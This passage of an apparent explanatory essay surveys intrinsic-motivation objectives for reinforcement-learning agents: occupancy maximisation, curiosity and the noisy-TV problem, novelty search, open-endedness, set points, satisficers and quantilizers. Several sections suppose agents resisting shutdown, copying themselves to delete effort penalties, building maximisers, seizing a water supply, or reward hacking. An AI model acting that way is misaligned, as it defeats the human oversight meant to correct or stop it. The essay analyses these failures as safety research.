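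In the next test, balancing a pole on a cart, a run ended if the cart reached the edge or the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. The agent rewarded for survival kept the pole almost upright. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side across the permitted range, which the researchers describe as dancing. They then made the controls unreliable in half of the arena. Agents with β at 0 avoided that half, whereas agents that were rewarded for state entropy spent more time there, which in some cases shortened their life expectancy considerably.

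In another experiment, an agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time, because using the lever was just another action. With β at 1, the agent left it open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up some use of the lever and the pet gains freedom. But the agent gains only because the pet's movements are random. It would have no such reason to free a pet that moved predictably, and it would value random movement caused by panic as much as random movement in play.

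Finally, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot without any reward, using neural networks to estimate the values. A run ended if the robot's body touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to balance, walk, jump and spin, while a robot rewarded for survival mostly stayed in place. When the researchers added food and made starvation possible, the occupancy-seeking robot went directly to the food, then wandered.

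These behaviours depend on some states having fewer available actions than others, because of hunger, walls or predators. If every state had the same number of actions and β were 0, every state would have the same value and the best policy would be a random walk.

### Comparisons with other standards

The same paper compares the principle with empowerment and with *expected free energy*. Agents minimise expected free energy in *active inference*, a theory in which they act to reach preferred states and to reduce their uncertainty about the world. In the four rooms, an agent that maximised empowerment moved back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. On the cart, it kept the pole close to upright. The agent that minimised expected free energy also became predictable, and the researchers prove that its best policy is random only when actions tie.

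The researchers who proposed the principle ran this comparison and judged the agents mainly by how varied their behaviour was, which is what the principle maximises by definition. They also gave every agent full knowledge of its state. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, points out that the part of expected free energy that favours informative observations has no effect when an agent already knows its state. He also disputes that active inference must produce deterministic behaviour, because a fuller version of the theory also rewards variety in the choice of policy.

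A later experiment partly answers the first of these objections. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't see everything relevant. The agent treats its *belief*, a set of probabilities for the facts it can't see, as part of its state. It then chooses actions with nearly the same equation as before, averaging over what it might observe and how its belief would change.

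The test was a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent could tell whether a source had food only by visiting it. In one version, a full source had an 80% chance of staying full at each step, and an empty one had a 20% chance of refilling. An agent that had just seen food was certain the source was full, but after the agent left, its confidence fell to 80%, then 68%, then 61%, and continued towards 50%.

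With plenty of energy, the occupancy agent explored and often crossed between the two corners. When its energy was at about half the maximum or less, it acted more predictably and headed for food. The active inference agent mostly stayed near one source, where it could both eat and check whether food was available. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then adjusted how random its choices were. At a setting where the two agents had similar lifespans and randomness, the occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, and the active inference agent made 3.8.

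The active inference agent survived longer as its choices became less random. An agent that only needs to avoid starvation in this grid would therefore do better to stay beside one food source than to keep crossing between them. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead, and the corners are eight moves apart. The researchers judged that a ten-step version would take too much computation. They also expect active inference agents to explore more in worlds where more is uncertain, so the comparison may reflect this small grid as much as the theories.

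### What counts as an action

The closet in the four-door example has a value of 0 because it has only one action. If it had four buttons that did nothing, the agent would value it at 13.86, as much as the workshop. With 16 such buttons, the closet would be worth 27.73 and the agent would go in. The designer could group buttons that have the same effect into a single action, which would also reduce the noise room's value to 0 when β is 0. But then the designer has to judge which differences matter, as with POWER and empowerment.

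Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discuss a version that measures how far the agent's choices depart from choosing evenly among the available actions, which removes any advantage from having more actions. Every room in the example would then score 0, and the agent would pick each door a quarter of the time, including the door to the closet. They reject this version because the agent would move at random, without regard to absorbing states. An agent that follows their principle therefore avoids death only because its model lists fewer actions when it is dead than when it is alive. They don't address how an agent would learn which actions are available.

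Continuous controls add a problem because the entropy of the agent's choices depends on the units of measurement. If an agent chooses uniformly over a range of width w, the standard formula gives an entropy of ln w. For a lever with a range of half a metre, this is −0.69 in metres and 3.91 in centimetres. If death has a value of 0, the agent should prefer death when the designer uses metres and avoid it when the designer uses centimetres.

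Kiefer has a more basic objection to giving death zero entropy. When an organism dies, its body breaks down and disperses, which increases the entropy of the whole system. An agent that valued all entropy should therefore find death attractive. An agent following the occupancy principle avoids death only because someone has already divided the world into an agent with actions and everything else. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote refer to Kiefer's view that the need to stay alive is explicit in active inference but implicit in the occupancy principle. In their own program, they set the value of every state without energy to zero.

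### Variety without a purpose

The principle does help with loops. A robot that keeps turning left and right in front of an open door will eventually go through it, because every available action has a nonzero probability, but this can take a long time. In the workshop, all four actions are equally likely at every step. If a useful task required ten particular actions in a row, the agent would get them right about once in a million attempts. If one of the four states set off a fire alarm, the agent would go there a quarter of the time.

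It also protects less against irreversible mistakes than it might seem to. Suppose agents choose a door before their designer decides what they should do. With β at 0, about half of them will be in the noise room, where they can't carry out any instruction.

An agent that discounts the future too heavily can also choose a dead end that takes a while to close. Suppose a fifth door leads to a ballroom with 16 actions at every step, but after 20 steps the floor gives way and the agent falls into the closet and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ballroom is worth 24.4, so the agent prefers it to the workshop. With a discount factor of 0.99, the workshop is worth 138.6 and the ballroom only 50.5, so the agent avoids the ballroom.

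Avoiding every absorbing state isn't always desirable either, because permanent shutdown is one. If the workshop had a fifth button that switched the agent off for good, the agent would press it about once in a million steps, and it would have the same reason to stop anyone else from pressing it. A designer could make shutdown more attractive by adding harmless internal actions to it, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, but if there were many more than four, the agent would try to get itself shut down.

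## Do curiosity and the search for novelty avoid dead ends?

An agent can score well on empowerment or path entropy without learning anything. Curiosity rewards are meant to encourage learning. They are *intrinsic rewards*, which an agent computes from its own experience without being given a task. The reward shrinks as a place becomes familiar, so the agent should have a reason to stay out of closets and break out of loops.

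### Four kinds of curiosity

Researchers have tried four main rewards for curiosity. *Count-based* rewards are larger for observations the agent has rarely made, for example 1/√n the nth time it makes the same observation. *Prediction-error* rewards measure how wrong the agent's forecast was, and *learning-progress* rewards measure how much its forecasts have improved. *Information-gain* rewards measure how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

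The four-door example shows how prediction error and information gain differ. Suppose the agent knows that the noise room is random and that the four workshop buttons lead to four different states, but not which button leads where. Its prediction error is its *surprise*, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to what it then saw. In the workshop, it tries a new button at each step. The table gives the average surprise and information gain in bits.

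| Step | Workshop: surprise | Workshop: information | Noise room: surprise | Noise room: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 and later | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the workshop, the agent learns from every surprise. After three presses it can work out where the last button leads and has nothing left to learn. In the noise room its forecasts never improve, so learning progress and information gain are both zero, but the surprise never ends. A count-based reward of 1/√n hardly distinguishes the two rooms. Over 100 steps it adds up to about 34.5 in either, compared with 18.6 in the closet.

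### The noisy television

An agent that maximises prediction error will therefore choose the noise room and stay. Researchers call this the *noisy television problem*, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a screen full of static and never looks away. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four possible causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, a random outcome, missing information or too simple a model, and training that failed to find the best model. Only the shortage of examples is a good reason to explore further.

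*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that even an agent with a perfect model of a random process has an average prediction error equal to the entropy of the process, so it will seek out whatever has the most entropy. A predictable process that is too complicated for the agent's model can also trap it. The study also showed why people persisted with the idea. Agents with no reward except curiosity learned to play many Atari games, and two of them playing Pong against each other learned to keep up a rally.

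According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the noisy TV problem appeared in 1991, soon after the first curiosity rewards, and the first proposed solution was to reward the agent for prediction errors that shrink over time. A later approach was to predict only those features of the world that the agent can influence. The agent then ignores static it can't affect, but the approach fails if the agent has a remote control, because the random pictures then depend on its actions.

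*Random network distillation* rewards novelty without predicting the future. A fixed, randomly generated network converts each observation into numbers, a second network learns to reproduce them, and the agent is rewarded for the second network's error. Since the same observation always gives the same numbers, the error should vanish for anything the agent sees often enough. But images that never repeat can keep the error high. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a reward that could keep an agent watching a screen forever if it showed an infinite series of new images, though not if it switched between a few preset ones.

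A curiosity reward can also leave an agent with a less accurate model than moving at random would. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) used a 30-by-30 grid with a predictable half and a half that shows 200 random binary digits on every visit, and measured how well each agent's model predicted the predictable half after 35,000 steps. Agents that moved at random ended with an average error of 2.35. Agents with the earliest curiosity reward, from 1991, ended at 7.11, about the size of the unavoidable error in the random half. Agents with a second version from the same year ended at 2.94. Each average comes from only five runs.

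### Paying for improvement

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built a learning-progress reward with two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The reward is

r = expected log error before the update − actual log error after it.

If the expected error was 0.8 and the actual error is 0.4, the reward is ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. When the agent watches static, the two errors come to match on average once the networks have learned how noisy it is, so the reward fades to zero. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the reward took about 150 steps to fade for both predictable and random images, compared with about 400 for an earlier method that estimates the noise and subtracts it. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least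 a fixed multiple of the information gained and is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that more reward means more learning.

The reward was tested on a car in a valley where only three randomly placed points earned any outside reward. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and returned a random observation. The table shows the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent visited.

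| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Learning progress lost the least when Hou and colleagues added noise, but several other methods explored more without noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version was also much smaller than the variation between the five runs. In a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit, learning progress reached more places than any other method when one wall showed static (1,434) and when an action triggered random pictures (1,340). Without noise, another method reached slightly more.

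The method also got further than expected in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most curious agents score nothing. It began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. Its intrinsic reward fell as the agent ran out of new places to explore, then rose sharply when the agent reached an unfamiliar region.

### The alarm environment

These experiments don't distinguish an agent that explores badly because its reward is poor from one that hasn't learned to maximise a good reward. To study the reward alone, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, assume that the agent maximises its reward perfectly, then check whether it ends up with the best evidence it could have had.

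Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently puts the machine in one of two modes. In *inspection* mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. In *play* mode, the display stays on, but the agent is never told whether the alarm will ring. The agent presses buttons to choose the digit on the display, and a coin toss determines the digit's colour. The agent already knows this rule, so it can't learn anything from the display. In both modes, it can observe the alarm if it rings.

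To compare two policies, Viteri and colleagues ask whether someone with only policy A's record could produce records like policy B's. The conversion may use random numbers and wait for a longer record, but it must work in every possible world without knowing which one is real. If A's record can be converted into records like B's but the reverse is impossible, A *strictly dominates* B.

An inspecting agent's record can easily be turned into an imitation of a playing agent's record by tossing coins for the colours and copying the observations of the alarm. The reverse fails because a playing agent's record doesn't contain the startup answer. If the alarm has been silent for a million steps, it may ring later or never, and the record looks the same either way. Any rule for filling in the answer must then be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds. If the agent inspects with probability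 s, the smallest achievable error is (1 − s)/2. For an agent that inspects with probability 0.6, this is 0.2, however long it watches afterwards.

This standard is demanding because the conversion must work in every world, including those where the alarm rings very late. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of ½ to the alarm never ringing, ¼ to it ringing at the first opportunity, ⅛ to it ringing at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that plays would be 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring, but its remaining doubt would still count against it. If average accuracy were enough, playing and inspecting would be equally good in the long run, and the only advantage of inspecting would be speed.

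### Which rewards choose the display?

Surprise is the sum of information about the world and noise, which makes the failure of prediction error easy to see. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas give these totals in bits:

| First choice | Information about the alarm | Noise | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1.68 | 1.00 | 2.68 |
| Play | 1.27 | 6.74 | 8.01 |

An agent that maximises information gain chooses to inspect, while one that maximises surprise chooses to play. Making the second agent more patient doesn't correct its choice, because the display keeps producing one random bit every time it changes.

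Count-based rewards also favour the display. After inspection, the agent sees at most two non-blank observations, the startup answer and a single ring. The display keeps showing all four combinations of digit and colour, so the agent's observations are spread over more kinds and each kind stays rarer. Over 1,000 steps, the count reward that Viteri and colleagues use can't exceed about 65 after inspection, while play can earn at least 85. They prove that every best policy chooses play when the agent sums its rewards over 64 or more steps.

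Empowerment also leads to play, since the buttons still control the digit there. The maximum occupancy principle does badly in a separate example with one informative action and one random action. When the principle gives full weight to unpredictable results, its best policy takes the informative action only a third of the time. In another small world, an agent that spreads its visits as evenly as possible over the states never takes the informative action.

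### When information gain works, and when it ties

Information gain favours inspection for every discount factor below 1 and for every fixed number of steps. But if the agent adds up its information for ever without discounting, inspection and play both total exactly 2 bits on average, although play takes longer to reach that total. The long-run objective closest to "learn as much as you can, however long it takes" therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer inspection.

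How we measure a change of belief also matters. Suppose an agent faces 16 equally likely worlds, each described by four binary digits. It can learn all four digits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and at most 3 for the second. But one published alternative adds up how far the probabilities move at each step. Learning all four digits at once then earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 for each, or 3 in total without discounting. An agent with this reward therefore chooses to learn three digits separately rather than all four at once.

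*Compression progress*, a relative of learning progress, rewards the agent for finding shorter descriptions of what it has seen. Viteri and colleagues test it with a machine that has two buttons. One button reveals an unknown digit about the world, the other gives the result of a coin toss, and the machine then repeats the first result for ever. Either way the record is a random digit repeated, so a scoring program can't identify the informative record without information about how the buttons are wired. Whichever button a best policy presses first, that button gives the coin toss under one of the possible wirings. The proof shows only that one best policy can be bad under one of the wirings. It doesn't cover scoring programs that are given the wiring, and it doesn't cover every kind of learning-progress reward.

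If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability, a strictly better-informed policy always has higher total information gain. This guarantee doesn't cover the alarm example, because the alarm has infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, by adding up how badly a policy's record imitates the records of a list of other policies. But they prove that no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy.

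Their tests of this approach had mixed results. In 22 small groups of worlds, they calculated the best three-step policies under several objectives. An objective based on imitation errors left a smaller worst-case error than a standard belief-based reward in 18 groups, tied in two and lost in two, but they designed this comparison after looking at those cases. An earlier benchmark, with a pass mark set in advance, produced no wins, five ties and five losses against the same reward. They don't claim that their objective is better in practice, and none of the results covers agents that have to learn from experience. They also disclose that AI systems contributed throughout, including to the proofs. The mathematical results come with formal proofs that a computer can check, but someone still needs to check separately that each formula matches the published method it represents.

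### A well-informed dead end

An agent can gather good evidence and still have few options. The inspecting agent is in a machine with a dead display, so nothing it does changes what it sees. By the standard of empowerment, it has entered a dead end, even though it has useful information there. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this difference, since being able to imitate a display's output doesn't turn the display back on.

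In the original four-door example, the agent knows how every room works, so its information gain is zero everywhere and it has no reason to prefer the workshop to the closet. The same happens to any curious agent that finishes learning, so curiosity can keep an agent out of a dead end only while it has something left to learn.

Curiosity can also lead an agent into a dead end. Suppose the agent thinks that a certain switch has a 50% chance of destroying it. Pressing the switch would give it 1 bit of information, assuming it registers the result before it stops working. While the agent has plenty of other things to learn, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because destruction would end its learning. Once it has learned everything else, pressing the switch is the only way to gain another bit, so it presses. For the same reason, it would eventually break a vase to find out whether it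 breaks. A penalty for destruction would stop the agent, but curiosity doesn't include one.

Curiosity also may not keep an agent out of loops. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) observes that the usual curiosity rewards encourage an agent to stay in interesting states or keep returning to them. Designers often make the reward decay with each visit, which eventually moves the agent on, but until then the agent repeats itself because it is still rewarded for doing so.

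### Novelty instead of a goal

In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed searching for novelty without an objective. Their method, *novelty search*, favours attempts that do something earlier attempts haven't done. This can help in a maze, for example. Suppose a robot is three metres from the exit but separated from it by a wall, and the only way round first takes it ten metres away. If the robot scores higher the closer it is to the exit, the first part of the correct route lowers its score, so it stays by the wall. Researchers call such a problem *deceptive*. A robot that seeks novelty soon runs out of new things to do by the wall and tries somewhere else.

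Stanley and Lehman later extended this claim to discovery in general. They argued that the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal, so rewarding resemblance can rule them out, and that it may be better to collect interesting "stepping stones" and see where they lead. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument.

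POET, a program from 2019, supports the idea. It trained a population of walking agents, each paired with its own terrain, while the terrains gradually changed. From time to time it moved agents to other terrains. Some agents eventually crossed terrain that agents trained directly on it failed to cross.

Novelty search runs many separate attempts, and an attempt that ends in a pit uses only a little computing time. An agent with one continuing life can't discard its failures. The success of novelty search is therefore evidence about how to find good policies in a simulator, but only weak evidence about what an agent should pursue once it is running.

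Novelty alone also gives little direction in a large space. A panel with 50 on/off switches has about 10¹⁵ settings, and each is new the first time an agent tries it. An agent that tried a million settings a second would need about 36 years to try them all.

### Does superhuman AI need open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define an *open-ended* system as one whose products are both novel and learnable to some observer. The observer sees the first t products and predicts a later one, product T. The products are novel if, for any t and T, some product after T has a larger expected prediction error. They are learnable if seeing more of the earlier products always lowers the expected error for product T. Plain static isn't novel in this sense because it never becomes harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, since earlier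 channels don't help the observer predict the next.

They then argue that open-endedness is essential to superhuman AI. A superhuman system, by definition, can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, so it has to discover things that people haven't. A fixed collection of human data is unlikely to teach it how, because people seldom record how inventions and ideas came about, and because producing something new depends on what already exists. The system therefore has to run its own experiments and build on the results.

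Even if this is right, it shows only that a superhuman system must be able to keep making discoveries, not that discovery should be its goal. Researchers trying to cure a disease can produce a long series of surprising results, and they can stop when they have the cure.

The systems that Hughes and colleagues cite as open-ended also ran out of novelty or stayed narrow. AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing itself, kept finding strategies that surprised experts, but only in Go. AdA, a later agent, learned games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its novelty levelled off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop once its agents can cross every terrain its settings can describe. In each case, the designers' choice of environment limited how much the system could discover.

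### What counts as interesting?

The definition depends on an observer, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the observer's measure of error determines what is interesting. A mouse could find aircraft designs novel but never learn from them, and an alien engineer might understand them but find nothing new. An observer who already knew perfect Go strategy would see no novelty in AlphaGo's successor.

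This makes the definition flexible, but it also lets in some dull systems. One example is a screen that shows the running total of a series of coin tosses, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. After ten tosses, the best prediction of any later total is the current one. The expected squared error is 10 for the total at toss 20 and 100 for the total at toss 110, so later totals are harder to predict. If the observer waits until toss 100, the expected squared error for toss 110 falls to 10, so seeing more totals improves the prediction. The screen is therefore both novel and learnable under the formal definition, although it shows only accumulated noise.

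The observer could use a measure of error that ignores coin tosses, but somebody has to decide that coin tosses don't matter. Hughes and colleagues favour human observers for this reason. They also suggest guiding the search with language models, because these have learned a great deal about what people find interesting. That would help with the panel of switches, since a model could probably pick out the settings worth trying. But a model's rating is only a proxy for human interest, and a search that optimises it for long enough may find things that rate highly but that people don't care about. What people find interesting can also be bad for them, as with a new poison or a new kind of fraud.

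### Safety objections

Some of the risks that Hughes and colleagues discuss follow directly from the aim of open-endedness. An open-ended system has to be unpredictable, which makes it hard to oversee, and it often has no explicit objective that a designer could correct. They say that directing such a system while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem. Without direction in a broad field, it may spend its time on obscure theorems or useless proteins. If it can act in the real world, its experiments have real consequences.

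They offer one reason for optimism. If a system's discoveries become too hard for people to follow, they are no longer learnable to a human observer, so the system no longer counts as open-ended for humans. Designers who want open-endedness in this sense must keep the results understandable to people. But this requirement applies only to the designers. If the system's own model acts as the observer, as in several of the methods they propose, its products could remain novel and learnable to it long after people had lost track. They point out that this might happen with a system that has a better memory than ours.

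One proposal is to borrow protections from other research, such as ways to explore safely and penalties on side effects. These would have to come from outside the search for novelty, because an accident nobody has seen before is as novel as an invention.

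## Do set points and limits work better than maximising?

An agent that maximises empowerment, varied futures or novelty never reaches a point where it has done enough. Living things mostly pursue what they need only up to a point. A person needs water, but too much is dangerous, and someone who has drunk enough has no reason to look for more. Designers can build a similar stopping point into an agent by penalising it for having too much of something as well as too little, making each further gain count for less than the one before, or having it settle for a good action instead of searching for the best one.

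### Set points

A *set point* is a target level that a quantity should stay near. Biologists call the process of holding such quantities steady *homeostasis*. The simplest formula adds up squared deviations:

loss = w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …,

where x is the current level of each quantity, t is its target and w is its importance. Being 3 above the target costs as much as being 3 below. Because of the squares, one quantity that is off by 2 costs more than two that are each off by 1, so the agent attends first to whatever is furthest from its target. Designers often add a band around the target where deviations cost nothing, which saves the agent from making endless tiny corrections.

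Set points limit the damage from a mistaken objective, which is the best argument for them. Suppose a designer tells a robot to give a plant 2 litres of water a week when 1.5 would be better. The plant gets half a litre too much each week. If the designer had rewarded the robot for every litre, the robot would have flooded the greenhouse. An agent can also stop acting while all its quantities are on target, which is sensible when a task ends.

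But set points do little to keep an agent out of dead ends. If a sealed room kept every quantity at its target, an agent that cared only about those quantities would have no reason to avoid it.

### Diminishing returns

Some things, such as money or knowledge, have no natural target. Economists usually describe their value with a *concave* function, which rises more and more slowly. A common choice is the logarithm:

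reward = w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂.

Suppose an agent divides 10 hours between two goals, and its progress on each, x₁ and x₂, is proportional to the time it spends. With a linear reward, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, it spends all 10 hours on the goal with the higher weight, even if the weights are 1.01 and 1. With a logarithmic reward, w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂, it divides its time in proportion to the weights, so the first goal gets 5.02 hours. A small mistake in the weights then causes only a small mistake in behaviour, which is the strongest reason to use a concave reward like this one. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) points out that a linear sum is adequate only if the goods are perfect substitutes. Left and right shoes are not, because extra right shoes are worth almost nothing without matching left ones.

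Diminishing returns can also discourage repetition. If nobody tells an agent that a job is done, it may keep cleaning a clean table. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a household agent that earns less for each further action of a similar kind, although cleaning a second table still counts. They consider simple homeostatic signals insufficient because an agent driven by needs such as hunger only reacts, and has no basis for choosing between longer-term aims such as achievement and pleasure. Their agent weighs seven values instead, and they report that it behaved coherently over the long run, while an agent driven by needs did not. An evaluator still has to judge which actions are similar, which again means deciding which differences matter.

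A logarithm never stops rising, however, so an agent with one such goal and nothing else to do would keep gathering more.

### Unlimited effort for a limited goal

A set point limits how much of a quantity an agent wants, but the agent can still work endlessly to become more certain that it has reached that level, like the agent that was already 99% sure of passing its test. Suppose a robot has to keep 100 litres of water in a tank, and its gauge has random errors with a spread of 1 litre. If it averages n independent readings and then corrects the level, its expected squared deviation is 1/n. This never reaches zero, so without a penalty for readings, another one is always worth taking. With a penalty of 0.001 per reading, the robot stops after 32.

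A band works better. If deviations of up to 10 litres carry no penalty, one reading leaves less than a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of being outside the band, so almost any penalty for taking readings makes a second one pointless. But the designer has to set a penalty for every kind of effort and harm, and the agent may find an action that has none. For example, it could copy its own program, delete the effort penalty from the copy, and leave the copy to guard the tank constantly. Making the copy takes little effort, so even an agent penalised for effort might do it.

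A *satisficer* has the same weakness. It accepts any action a that meets a threshold τ:

E[U(a)] ≥ τ,

where U is the score. The strongest case for this rule is that an agent with no need for the very best score has less reason to try extreme strategies. But the rule doesn't say which of the acceptable actions to take. If the four-door example has rewards of 1 per step in the corridor and 0.9 in the workshop, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 may enter either room. It may also build a maximiser, since a maximiser would easily meet the threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as an obvious objection to satisficing.

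*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes a newer form of the idea, in which the agent meets targets for several criteria on average. An average alone is a loose constraint, because an agent that must collect 5 cans on average could collect 10 half the time and none the other half.

Looking far ahead makes the problem of effort worse. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that must keep itself intact over a long time needs as much control as possible over anything that might affect it, and should therefore maximise its empowerment. They consider this an advantage and outline a framework for testing it, but report no experiments. If they are right, modest targets can produce the same pressure for control as unlimited ones. An agent whose goal is to keep exactly 100 litres in a tank forever has a reason to take over the water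 supply and to prevent anyone from switching the agent off.

### Quantilizers

The 2015 announcement introduced a proposal by MIRI's Jessica Taylor that tries to avoid these problems. A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution*, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random:

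Q(a) = D(a)/q if action a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

Here D(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability remains.) Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, the same limit applies to the expected value of any harm c that is never negative:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The designer therefore gets a bound on harm without having to identify the harmful actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but someone who searches the heap as hard as possible using a faulty standard might end up with a bad one.

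Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the bound into a performance guarantee. He splits an action's true value into its measured score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its average score minus k/q. *When to Use Quantilization* supports the assumption about k by arguing that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

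As an illustration, suppose scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 0.5.

| Fraction q | Average score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

Sampling from the top 10% works best here. Sampling from the top 1% loses the whole advantage over imitation. A designer who doesn't know k can't find the best q, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent might adjust its own threshold as it learns.

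Carey also proves that the guarantee no longer holds if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. A person's ordinary actions may do enough unmeasured good to offset a few terrible ones, so the average looks fine. But the quantilizer may keep the terrible actions and drop the ordinary ones.

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer won't hand its decisions to a maximiser if the base distribution makes this extremely unlikely. But people run optimisation software every day, so a distribution learned from office workers might not make it unlikely enough. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli's extension of the POWER results, also covers quantilizers. A base distribution that treats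 all outcomes alike doesn't single out seizing power as unusual.

### Small risks over many decisions

Suppose a base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster at each decision. A quantilizer that samples from its top 1% has a chance of at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. The risk is this high only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. But over 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. The base policy's own risk over the same period would be about 1%.

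The problem is worse when harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a person takes each of them once in 1,000 opportunities. The probability of all three is one in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately from the top 1% could take each one with a probability of 1 in 10, and all three with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is a million times the original risk. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

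One remedy is to rank whole plans instead of single actions, which would limit the risk in the three-step case to one in 10 million. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to Markov decision processes and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. But the top 1% of long plans may be hardly better than average. If a plan contains 10,000 independent decisions, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 100, high and low scores nearly cancel out, and the top 1% of plans average only 50.8 per decision. A quantilizer that picked from the top 1% at every decision would average 99.5.

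This helps explain why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of weaker optimisation. The paper doesn't expect it to be an efficient safety measure because it restricts all of the agent's planning. The paper also discusses limiting only the planning horizon. Developers don't update the agent on outcomes beyond a certain time, which removes the incentive for long schemes but keeps short-term performance. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this training, combined with feedback from an approver, avoided multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents. However, somebody else then has to judge the long-run consequences, which a long-run objective was supposed to cover.

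Carey's experiments with quantilizers had mixed results. He used three simulated games with deliberately poor proxies. In the first, the agent had to drive a car to a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In the second, it had to make a one-legged robot hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, it could gain points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than those agents on the true objective.

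Simple imitation of the human players was harder to beat. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car and pinball games, and only the hopping-game quantilizer that used the top 1% of attempts clearly did better. The theory guarantees good results only in the pinball game, so the guarantee poorly predicted where the method would help. One reason may be that neural networks trained on a limited number of human attempts only approximate a true quantilizer.

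### The dark room problem

Another way to define "enough" is to have an agent keep its surprise low. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, from which active inference developed, describes living things roughly this way. Surprise is again −log₂ p, the quantity that some curious agents try to maximise. The obvious objection is that an agent that minimises surprise should go into a dark room and stay there. In the four-door example, it would stay in the closet, where nothing ever changes. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version of the objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says that the dark room's "dead-end status" in biology shows that life is about more than reducing surprise.

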